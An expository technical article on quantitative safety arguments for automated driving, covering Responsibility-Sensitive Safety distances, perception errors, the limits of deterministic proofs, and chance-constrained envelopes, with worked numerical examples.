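# Quantitative safety arguments for autonomous systems under perception uncertainty

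## Safety envelopes, perception errors and quantitative claims

A quantitative safety argument for an autonomous system is an evidence-based case that the probability of the system causing harm or entering a dangerous state is no higher than a stated value. Most work on these arguments concerns self-driving cars, and some concerns robots that move among people and obstacles. These machines act on an estimate of their surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, software turns the data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and a planner uses the list to choose the next action. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls this list a world model and traces its errors to causes including the environment, the sensing hardware and the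 perception software.

Engineers often protect an autonomous system with a safety envelope, which is the set of states, such as distances and speeds, from which a prescribed response avoids a collision under stated assumptions. *Safe AI* (2022) describes an envelope as an under-approximation of the sufficiently safe states, so it may exclude some harmless states but should include no dangerous ones. An envelope can come with a mathematical proof, but the proof concerns true distances and speeds, and the vehicle has only estimates of these. A deterministic envelope, which the vehicle computes by treating its measurements as exact, therefore comes with no figure for how often the vehicle will be in danger.

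### One car following another

The best-known deterministic envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Its simplest rule covers two cars in a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call the gap between them safe if the rear car avoids a collision in a particular worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for, the rear car goes on accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then the rear car brakes at some guaranteed rate until it stands still. The smallest safe gap is

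$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right)$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake,
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that delay,
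- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards,
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking by the front car that the rule allows for.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The fourth, which is subtracted, is the front car's braking distance.

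Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 m and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8 ≈ 120.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16 ≈ 56.3 m. The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79.1 m.

That figure depends heavily on the parameters. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the same example acceleration and braking rates but a response time of 0.3 s, which reduces the distance to 69.9 m. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the original 79.1 m would fall to 39.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that setting no limit on the front car's braking amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary. This would increase the distance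 in the example to 135.4 m, and they concede that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. Such a rule reduces permissiveness, which Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define as how free a system is to operate without violating its safety constraints.

The rule is attractive because a computer can check it on the spot. Hasuo stresses that the condition depends only on present positions and speeds, yet any car that satisfies it and then makes the prescribed response is safe from then on. The proof covers every behaviour of the front car within the stated limits.

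### How perception goes wrong

A perception error is any difference between the true scene and the system's estimate of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four types. The system can miss an object, report one that does not exist, get a real object's position or speed wrong, or misread what a detected object means, as with the colour of a traffic light. Hoss and colleagues group much the same errors by whether the uncertainty concerns an object's existence, its state or its class. They illustrate uncertainty about class with a pedestrian whom the software labels a cyclist.

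Safety depends on whether the system recognises dangers, so "miss" and "ghost" are most useful as names for errors about dangers. A miss is a real danger that the system does not register, and a ghost is a danger that it registers when there is none. Overlooking a car can cause a miss, but so can a wrong measurement. In the example above, a true gap of 75 m is too short. If the system measures it as 85 m, it misses the danger even though it has detected the car ahead. If the true gap is 85 m and the system measures 75 m, it produces a ghost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard misses as plainly dangerous, because the car will not respond when it should, and ghosts as dangerous mainly at high speed, when a car brakes hard for no reason with another close behind.

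The size of a perception error is a poor guide to its consequences. The same authors describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. A position error of 5 m is only about 3% of the distance, but it can move the vehicle's estimated position from the roadside into the lane. The car can carry on if the vehicle is on the roadside, but must immediately start slowing at 3 m/s² if it is in the lane. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds a risk estimator on this observation. The estimator rates a failure by its effect on the planned motion, so a gross failure can be low-risk and a seemingly benign one high-risk. A detector's average accuracy therefore does not measure the probability of a dangerous mistake.

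Errors also differ in how they repeat. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. A radar whose readings scatter by a metre around the true distance has a random error, while a camera mounted at a slight tilt, so that every car appears three metres farther away than it is, has a systematic one. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the systematic one. A correction can remove a systematic error only if the error is known, and JCGM notes that the causes may be unknown. Even after a correction, some doubt remains about whether it was adequate, as Czarnecki and Salay (2018) remark in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. The distinction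 matters when assigning probabilities to errors. If errors were purely random and independent, ten camera images in a second would give the system ten separate chances to notice a pedestrian, but software that fails on pedestrians in a certain kind of coat may well fail on all ten images.

Koopman and colleagues separate aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which includes wrong models of the environment. Better sensors would not remove all epistemic uncertainty. A car could measure the gap ahead to the millimetre and still have the wrong envelope, because the minimum-distance formula contains several quantities that a range sensor cannot measure. The rear car's braking depends on road friction and brake wear. The front car's braking depends on its tyres, any modifications its owner has made, and even the driver's leg strength. Few vehicles can brake harder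 than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads.

Machine learning adds further sources. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven for perception software that developers train on labelled examples:

- vagueness in the concept itself (who counts as a pedestrian?),
- gaps in the situations that the developers collected,
- scenes that are hard to read because of distance or obstruction,
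- the properties of the sensors,
- mistakes by the people who label the data,
- doubt about what the model has learned,
- differences between the training data and the situations on the road.

Sensor quality is one of the seven entries. Several of the others are hard to quantify, especially the last, because the situations nobody thought to collect are also missing from the test data.

### Leaving the envelope without hitting anything

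An envelope violation occurs when the true state lies outside the true envelope, regardless of the system's estimate. If the true gap is 75 m and the true minimum is 79.1 m, the car is in violation even if it estimates the gap at 85 m. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability of a closely related event, in which the actual envelope, the one the vehicle would compute if it could observe everything, is larger than the one it applies. This event is not necessarily a violation, because the car may keep more distance than its applied envelope requires.

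Under RSS, every collision is preceded by a violation, because the gap must become unsafe before it reaches zero. An upper bound on the probability of violations is therefore also an upper bound on the probability of collisions, though it may be a very loose one. The minimum distance allows for a front car that brakes with full force at the worst moment and a rear car that responds late and gently, and these seldom coincide. A violation also need not be the rear car's fault. Another driver can cut in, or the front car can brake and immediately increase the required distance. RSS then requires the rear car to brake, and if it does so in time, there is no collision.

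In recordings of ordinary traffic, vehicles break the RSS distance far more often than they collide. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) describes the highD data set, drone footage of German motorways near Cologne, as covering about 110,500 vehicles, 45,000 km and 447 hours of driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied lengthwise and sideways RSS distances to this data, with parameters that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb (keep half your speed in km/h as a distance in metres). It found 99,656 pairs of vehicles that broke the RSS distance at least once. One vehicle can belong to several pairs, so this is not a share of drivers, but violations were clearly common. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) lists 3,276 km of car-following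 from the same recordings without a collision. Kruber and colleagues also checked by hand 36 tracks with a time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) of 0.8 s or less. Five were recognition faults, two involved a vehicle straying partly into the lane from the next one, and the rest came from lane changes, often at a point where the two vehicles' paths no longer overlapped.

The safety envelope can still identify dangers that time-to-collision misses. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, observes that an automatic emergency braking system based on time-to-collision would count driving 3 cm behind another car at 36 km/h as "safe" if both cars hold the same speed, because the gap is not closing. RSS classes the same situation as dangerous, and most passengers would agree. But the number of times a car was "unsafe" per thousand hours means little unless the report specifies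 which kind of event was counted.

### The five parts of a quantitative claim

A quantitative claim must first specify the event, then the unit of exposure, maximum probability, operating conditions and confidence level.

People tend to underrate how much a safety limit depends on its unit, such as per decision or per hour. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) describes a robot that changes its path as new information arrives. The path it is following always has a collision probability below 0.3, but the robot collides with probability 0.51 over the whole run. (Two independent risks of 0.3 give the same total, 1 − 0.7 × 0.7.) Cars make decisions far more often. Mobileye's planner makes one every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one violation per million decisions would allow a violation probability of up to 3.6% per hour. The real figure could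 be much lower if errors cluster, as systematic errors do, but one can't infer that from the per-decision limit.

The operating conditions, which standards call the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and traffic that the claim covers. Drones recorded the highD data in sunshine and light wind between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so no rate from those recordings applies to a wet night.

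The confidence level is how often the statistical procedure behind a limit yields a true limit, and it is easy to confuse with the maximum probability. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* uses 3,276 collision-free kilometres to derive a failure rate of at most 0.0034, which works out as a rate per mile, at a confidence of 0.999. The confidence is high, but the limit is weak because it allows about one failure in 300 miles. Human drivers do much better, and 3,276 kilometres is too short a distance to demonstrate a rate as low as theirs.

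Here is one claim in successive versions, with invented figures:

1. The car follows other traffic safely.
2. The true gap to the car ahead never falls below the RSS minimum distance, computed from true speeds.
3. The probability that the true gap falls below that distance at least once in an hour of driving is at most 1 in 10,000.
4. On dry motorways in daylight, at up to 30 m/s, and leaving aside gaps that another driver has just made unsafe by cutting in or braking, that probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
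5. The limit in version 4 comes from test drives, by a procedure that yields a true limit at least 95 times in 100.

No observation could refute the first version of the claim. A single momentary violation would refute the second, so no real system could satisfy it. A tester could not work out from the third where to drive, although it sounds precise. The fourth makes clear what to record and that measuring the "true" gap requires an instrument better than the car's own sensors. The fifth adds how much evidence is enough.

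*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) states its goal in a similar form: a system that starts in a safe state should remain safe over a chosen number of time steps, $H$, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. The event is leaving the safe set, the unit is a stretch of $H$ steps, and the maximum probability is $\epsilon$. Converting this to an hourly figure requires knowing how long $H$ steps last.

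### The scale of the targets

The most common figure in this field is $10^{-9}$ per hour, or one event in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate the probability of a fatal accident in an hour of human driving at $10^{-6}$, and assume that society will accept autonomous vehicles only if they reduce this rate by a factor of 1,000. They say in a footnote that the estimate was inspired by air bags and aviation standards, and that $10^{-9}$ is the probability that an aircraft's wing spontaneously detaches in mid-air. This target is a developer's proposal, separate from regulators' targets, and it rests on a guess about public opinion and an analogy.

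The figure for human drivers is roughly the right order of magnitude, though somewhat high for the United States today. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Mobileye's paper equates a billion hours with thirty billion miles, an average of 30 miles per hour, and at that speed the American rate is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. A rate of $10^{-9}$ would therefore improve on the 2025 figure by a factor of about 330 instead of 1,000. NHTSA projects a slightly lower rate, 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, for the first quarter of 2026.

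A more serious difficulty is that the event to which the $10^{-9}$ figure refers changes during the paper. At first the figure is the hourly probability of a death. Later it is the probability of an accident for which the autonomous car is to blame. The paper illustrates this with an American who drives 300 hours a year and would have to live 3.3 million years to be in one. Finally, it is the probability of a safety-critical sensing mistake, either a miss or a ghost. Most accidents kill nobody, and many misses would not lead to an accident, so the same number becomes a much stricter requirement with each change. Spread evenly over 36,000 decisions an hour, the final version allows each decision an error probability of less than $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

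## What the proof behind a deterministic envelope shows

The proof that comes with RSS shows that a car following certain rules will not cause a collision as long as the rest of the world stays within certain limits. The proof contains no probabilities, so none of these targets follows from it. The targets are about how often the car breaks those rules or the world exceeds those limits.

### The theorem and its premises

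Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than the minimum distance, and they prescribe a "proper response" to it. Once the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car may keep accelerating, within the assumed limit, for at most the response time $\rho$. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not start moving while the situation is dangerous. They prove that, in a single lane, a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front.

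The proof is by induction over time. The car begins at a standstill and sets off only when the gap is safe. Suppose it has reached some later safe moment without a collision. If the gap never becomes dangerous after that, there is no collision, because a gap cannot shrink from a safe length to zero without first becoming dangerous. If the gap does become dangerous, the car still has just enough room to brake at the first dangerous moment, because the minimum-distance formula allows for exactly this response. The car therefore brakes without a collision until the gap is safe or it comes to a halt, and after a halt it sets off again only when the gap is safe. In both cases it reaches another safe moment, and the argument repeats.

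The same reasoning extends to several lanes. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and each car works out a separate limit for every neighbour and obeys the strictest. The proof shows that there are no collisions if all cars do this. A single car that does this among careless ones can still be hit, because in the middle lane of a busy motorway it cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, but it is guaranteed not to cause the collision.

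For the single lane, the proof needs all of the following:

- The front car never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ and never rolls backwards.
- The rear car's brakes deliver at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ on the road surface under its tyres.
- The rear car accelerates by no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during the response time.
- The front car's assumed braking rate is higher than the rear car's.
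- The rear car starts to brake within $\rho$ of the moment when the true gap becomes too short.

The last premise includes perception, because the response time is measured from when the danger actually begins. A car that recognises the danger two seconds late breaks the premise, however well it brakes afterwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully when they develop their driving policy, and address sensing errors later with an argument about combining independent detectors. Hasuo, writing five years after the first version of RSS, still lists perceptual uncertainty under future directions.

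### From a conditional to a probability

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, call the central lemma of an RSS rule "conditional safety", which is the right name for it. Let $C$ be a collision of the car's own making during an hour of driving, and let $A$ be the event that every premise holds throughout that hour. The theorem makes $C$ impossible when $A$ holds, so

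$$P(C) = P(C \text{ and not } A) \le P(\text{not } A) \le \sum_i P(\text{premise } i \text{ fails}).$$

The proof removes one term, the collisions that happen while every premise holds. It doesn't show how large $P(\text{not } A)$ is, and would be equally valid for a car whose cameras worked half the time. The bound may also be very loose, because most failures of a premise do no harm. If, for illustration, the premises failed once in 10,000 hours and one failure in 100 led to a collision, there would be one collision per million hours. The real values of both figures would have to come from evidence outside the proof.

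Weast (2020) goes further in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, concluding that "only sensing failures could possibly lead to a safety incident". The reasoning is that there should be no accidents if the vehicle perceives other road users accurately, they behave within the assumed bounds, and nothing else on the vehicle fails. This helps decide which sensing errors matter. For example, overlooking an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't change what the rules require. But the conclusion assumes that the other premises hold. An unexpected patch of ice breaks the premise about braking even if the vehicle has no fault and other drivers behave as assumed.

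### A noisy measurement at the limit

In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the minimum distance between them is 79.1 m. We now assume that the rear car measures its own speed exactly, but that its measurements of the gap and the front car's speed have independent Gaussian errors with zero mean and standard deviations of 1 m and 0.5 m/s respectively.

An error in the gap counts metre for metre. An error in speed counts for more, because the front car's braking distance is $v_f^2/(2a_{\text{max,brake}})$, which changes by 30/8 = 3.75 m for each 1 m/s. The difference between the measured margin and the true one therefore has a standard deviation of

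$$\sigma = \sqrt{1^2 + (3.75 \times 0.5)^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ m}.$$

If the car is exactly at its measured limit, it is actually too close half the time. The probability of a violation falls quickly as extra distance is added. With a margin $m$, it is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability per decision, then the effect of two further faults: a systematic error that makes every gap look 3 m longer, and a detector that misses the front car once in 10,000 decisions, where each miss counts as a violation.

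| Extra distance | Measured gap | Noise only | Noise and 3 m systematic error | Noise and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 79.1 m | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 6.6 m | 85.7 m | $10^{-3}$ | 0.05 | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 12.7 m | 91.9 m | $10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ |

The misses raise the $10^{-3}$ figure by only a tenth but multiply the $10^{-9}$ figure by 100,000, and no amount of extra distance would bring it below $10^{-4}$. The harm depends on how the misses cluster. At ten decisions a second, one miss in 10,000 decisions is 3.6 misses an hour. If each lasted a single decision, it would delay the response by a tenth of a second, which a designer could allow for in $\rho$. That allowance would not cover a detector that loses the car ahead for five seconds at a time.

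The noise-only column is also somewhat doubtful. Going from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ adds only six metres to the margin, but this depends on the Gaussian curve remaining accurate six standard deviations out. An error that large should occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving, so hardly anyone could check. If only the error's mean and standard deviation are known, the best general bound (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) requires a margin of 67 m for $10^{-3}$ and 67 km for $10^{-9}$. Averaging many readings would reduce the random part of the error, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car has time to collect enough of them to get below a rate like $10^{-9}$ per hour.

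In reply to the example as a whole, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a comfortable ride keeps the car well away from the boundary in most cases, so ordinary measurement errors will seldom make a dangerous situation look safe. This is plausible, and it means that 0.5 is far too pessimistic for a real car. But the probability of a violation now depends on how often the car comes near the boundary, so that frequency needs to be measured. It depends on the car's driving style and the surrounding traffic, neither of which the proof covers.

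### Assuming the worst about the sensors

The natural repair is to assume a hard limit on the measurement error instead of random noise. Suppose the gap error never exceeds 3 m and the speed error never exceeds 1.5 m/s. The car can then subtract 3 m from the measured gap and treat the front car as 1.5 m/s slower than it appears. In the example, this adds about 8.5 m to the following distance, and the theorem applies again without any probabilities.

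Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automate this repair. Their method represents the true state and the perceived state separately, with a rule for which true states are possible given the perceived one. The controller chooses its action from the perceived state, but safety depends on the true one. One of their examples is a pool whose temperature must stay between 30°C and 40°C, measured by a sensor that can be wrong by up to 3°C. If the sensor reads 29°C when the water is at 32°C, a controller that treats the reading as exact may heat by 11 degrees and bring the pool to 43°C. The repaired controller may take only actions that are safe for every possible true temperature. At a reading of 29°C the water could be anywhere from 26°C to 32°C, so it must heat by at least 4 degrees and at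 most 8.

This works only while the possible states are close enough together to share a safe action. If the sensor could be wrong by 6°C, the possible temperatures would span 12 degrees, and no single amount of heating would fit them all into a 10-degree band. Kobayashi and colleagues say the developer then needs either a better sensor or a weaker safety requirement. Their method can also work backwards to find the largest error a design tolerates, which gives the people building the perception system a specification to meet.

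The proof's weak point is its assumption that the errors never exceed fixed limits. In the car example, the limits of 3 m and 1.5 m/s are three standard deviations of the earlier noise. If the errors are really Gaussian, the widened envelope still fails in roughly 2 decisions out of 100,000. That probability may be acceptable, but the claim that the error never exceeds 3 m hides it. Koopman and colleagues warn against this practice, writing that setting "worst" cases that are only probably true "simply buries the problem".

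The repair does not work for missed detections, because a limit in metres has nothing to apply to when the car ahead is absent from the list of objects. The equivalent worst-case assumption would be that an undetected car might be just ahead at any moment, and a vehicle that planned for this could not drive. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested car-following controllers under noise, systematic error and missed detections together. With frequent misses, a controller called IDM never settled at the desired distance. Two others did settle without collisions, one of them slowly and cautiously, so a controller can be designed to tolerate some misses. However, these results are for the tested pattern of misses and do not bound how often a real detector fails. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside a separate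 share of the permitted risk for contexts in which a robot's vision model cannot detect hazards safely, which at least includes the problem in the risk calculation.

Some designs widen the envelope without claiming a strict limit. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds to the RSS distance a margin

$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o_f)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $o_f$ is a score for how well it can observe the road ahead, and $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The margin grows with speed and disappears when observability is perfect, leaving the ordinary RSS distance. This is sensible behaviour in fog. But the formula has no error distribution in it, so one can't read off a violation probability for any given score.

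### Brakes, roads and a gap in the formula

Braking rates would be uncertain even with better sensors, and Koopman and colleagues give reasons beyond worn brakes and modified cars. The coefficient of friction between tyre and road can exceed 1, so a rigorous proof can't set a maximum braking rate without restricting which tyres people may fit. A downhill slope reduces the force pressing the car onto the road and pulls the car forward. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, leaving less for braking. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get splashed by a puddle.

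Average road conditions are not much help either, since stopping depends on the strip of road under each tyre. The front car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. Conditions can also change halfway through the manoeuvre. In the paper's most extreme case, a car following at a large distance starts down an icy valley and cannot stop, while the car ahead slides up the far side and then back down into the following car.

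The paper also corrects the distance formula itself. The original compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car brakes harder, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car has the better brakes, the gap can be smallest in between. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before. The original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, since the rear car stops about 37 m sooner. But during the half-second response time the gap shrinks by

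$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2+4)(0.5)^2 = 0.75 \text{ m},$$

and the rear car is then going 3 m/s faster than the front one. It needs another 0.75 s to match speeds, during which it gains a further 3²/(2 × 4) ≈ 1.1 m. Two cars that started 1 m apart would therefore collide, although their calculated resting places are in the right order. The corrected formula requires about 1.9 m.

This does not refute the theorem, because the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the front car brakes harder, a premise Hasuo calls "crucial". But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest assuming stronger braking for a robotic car than for a human-driven one. An engineer who follows that advice for a robotic car behind an old lorry violates the premise, and nothing in the formula indicates this. The two-metre correction is small for a motorway gap, and matters more as an example of how easily someone can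 apply a proved formula where its proof does not hold.

### Proofs inside small operating regions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. Each region has strict limits on quantities such as braking ability, and within it the car keeps the distance that RSS requires for the worst combination of those quantities the region allows. Software estimates the current conditions and switches regions accordingly. In their account, the only probabilistic question is whether the selected region contains the car's actual situation. They prefer this approach to putting probability distributions into the distance formula, as methods based on chance constraints do, because they think that would lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

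In the illustration, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the response time is half a second. The required following distance ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m across regions defined by how hard each car can brake. On a good surface, where the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g and the front car at 0.7 to 1.0 g, the distance is 40.5 m. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the distance is 695 m. A single rule for all conditions would have to require 727 m everywhere, which other road users would not tolerate on a dry summer day.

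The selection of a region can use information that isn't an input to the distance formula. The car would switch to a region that allows for ice when temperatures are near freezing and a bridge is ahead, even if no sensor has detected any ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would switch to a region with a very low speed, because a child may follow. Each region also gives testers a definite worst case to try on a track. For situations outside all the planned regions, the car has defensive regions, and in most of them it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as stopping.

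Koopman and colleagues concede that the scheme might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but answer that it puts the uncertainty into a form that suits real driving. They have a point, because testers could use a friction gauge to investigate how often the car assumes a dry road when the road is icy. That is much more tractable than investigating how often the car is unsafe.

For a quantitative claim, however, the scheme only moves the uncertainty into the choice of region and the proof's other premises. The probability of a collision is at most the probability of selecting the wrong region plus the probability that some other premise fails. A car that selects the dry-road region on ice keeps a distance of 40.5 m when it needs 695 m, and the proof for the dry region doesn't apply. If the target probability is very small, either the selection must be almost as reliable as the target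 demands, or there must be evidence that wrong selections rarely lead to collisions. Dividing the conditions more finely shortens the distances but makes it easier to select the wrong region. The scheme also does little about a wrong measurement of the gap or an overlooked car, which can happen even in a correctly chosen region. The 2019 proposal leaves the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, so it gives no figure for the probability of selecting the wrong one.

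### What deterministic rules are good for

The rules are worth keeping even though they don't give a probability, because they do several other jobs well, including assigning responsibility. Hasuo describes the limits on braking, cutting in and so on as contracts between road users, under which the party that broke its contract is liable after a crash. A manufacturer can show from recorded data that its car followed the rules, provided the recording is accurate. The parameters determine what each driver may assume about the others, and therefore who is responsible, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. A probability distribution would be much harder to apply to a single accident.

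The rules also make it possible to check a planner that nobody fully understands. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the car most of the time, a monitor checks the RSS condition, and a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response when the condition is about to fail. The safety proof has to cover only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one can be a neural network of any size. Hasuo sees this as a way around two obstacles to proving a whole vehicle safe: the complexity of its software and the enormous number of driving situations that would each need a rule. In situations without a rule, the complex controller drives on a best-effort basis.

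For the planner itself, the proof replaces statistical evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that developers who relied on mileage alone would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The proof of a rule remains valid after such changes. Perception, braking and the behaviour of other drivers still need statistical testing, which is a great deal of work but better defined than testing everything at once.

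Eberhart and colleagues add that a proof has to state each of its assumptions, so outsiders can examine them one by one. Stating the assumptions also lets a designer plan for one that fails. In their main example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. One rule guarantees that the car reaches that place without a collision, but only if the surrounding vehicles hold a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back on the ordinary RSS rule, which still guarantees that it won't collide but not that it will reach its stopping place. Eberhart and colleagues prove both the stronger and the weaker guarantee for the combined system. The weaker one has assumptions of its own, and the car can only fall back if it notices that the other vehicle has changed speed.

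## Methods that bound the probability of leaving the envelope

A designer who wants a figure for the risk can build the uncertainty into the rule instead of assuming it away. The usual tool is a chance constraint, a requirement that a condition hold with at least a given probability. For one car following another, the condition is that the true gap $d$ is at least the true minimum distance $d_{\min}$:

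$$P(d \ge d_{\min}) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the maximum violation probability. The car can't check this directly, because it knows neither distance exactly. But if it has a probability distribution for its perception errors, it can work out how much extra measured distance would satisfy the requirement. Methods that do this produce the figure that a deterministic envelope lacks, provided that the distribution is right.

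### From an error distribution to a wider envelope

Call the gap minus the minimum distance the margin, and let $E$ be the amount by which the measured margin exceeds the true one. The true gap is too short exactly when $E$ is larger than the measured margin. The chance constraint therefore holds if

$$\hat{d} \ge \hat{d}_{\min} + q_{1-\epsilon},$$

where hats mark measured values and $q_{1-\epsilon}$ is a distance that $E$ exceeds with probability at most $\epsilon$. With the Gaussian errors assumed earlier for two cars at 30 m/s, this extra distance is 6.6 m for $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$.

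The 6.6 m figure also assumes that the gap error and the speed error are independent. A designer who doesn't know whether they are can split the permitted risk equally, allowing each error a probability of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ of exceeding its margin. The car then subtracts 3.3 m from the measured gap and treats the front car as 1.6 m/s slower than it appears. Together these add about 9.3 m, which is 2.7 m more than under independence. If the two errors always rose and fell together, the exact requirement would be about 8.9 m, so the split covers that case too.

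A wrong distribution is more serious. If it rains for a tenth of the driving time and rain doubles the errors, a car that keeps the 6.6 m margin has a violation probability at its measured limit of 6% in the rain and 0.7% averaged over all driving, which is seven times the stated maximum. Fitting one distribution to all the driving could bring the average back to $10^{-3}$, but the car would still be too close in the rain and farther back than necessary in the dry, so the distribution has to be right for the conditions in which the car is using it.

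Widening also leaves the system fewer permitted actions. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) describes safety filters that restrict the robot so much when its state estimate is uncertain that it gets stuck in a narrow passage, even though a safe path exists.

### A risk threshold for RSS

Bernhard and colleagues apply this idea to RSS. The designer chooses a risk threshold, and the method finds an envelope for which the cumulative probability that the actual envelope is larger does not exceed that threshold. The actual envelope is the one for a fully observed scene.

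They solve the problem with an iterative worst-case analysis of envelopes. A worst-case calculation can yield a probability. For example, the car could divide the possible true gaps and speeds into small cells and compute the largest extra distance that any state in each cell would require. It would then discard cells, starting with the most demanding, until the total probability of the discarded cells reached the threshold. The car would apply the largest extra distance required by any remaining cell. With the Gaussian errors above and a threshold of $10^{-3}$, this distance would approach 6.6 m as the cells became smaller.

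Bernhard and colleagues compared their envelope with several baseline safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. They found it let them adjust safety and performance according to the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. This is useful evidence that the threshold works as a control. But the experimenters supply the perception errors in a simulation, so the result does not show that a real sensor's errors would match the distribution given to the car.

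### When the uncertainty is about other drivers

An earlier method addresses a different uncertainty. Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, assume that the car sees the traffic correctly but does not know how the other drivers will behave. Their planner limits the expected share of time that the car spends in violation of its envelope:

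$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{time in violation}}{\text{total time}}\right] \le \beta.$$

In one illustration, the planner considers four possible futures. The first three have a probability of 0.3 each, and the car is in violation for two-thirds of the first, none of the second and one-third of the third. The fourth has a probability of 0.1, and the car is in violation for half of it before colliding. The risk is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35. The planner also estimates collision risk separately and tries to keep it near zero.

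These methods limit violations instead of collisions mainly because collisions are too rare to sample. Bernhard and Knoll put the human collision probability at roughly $10^{-7}$. Their planner simulates 20,000 continuations before each decision, so an event that rare would turn up about once in 500 decisions. Violations are frequent enough to estimate. Driving studies that Bernhard and Knoll cite found that people changing lanes are in violation for around 10–40% of the time.

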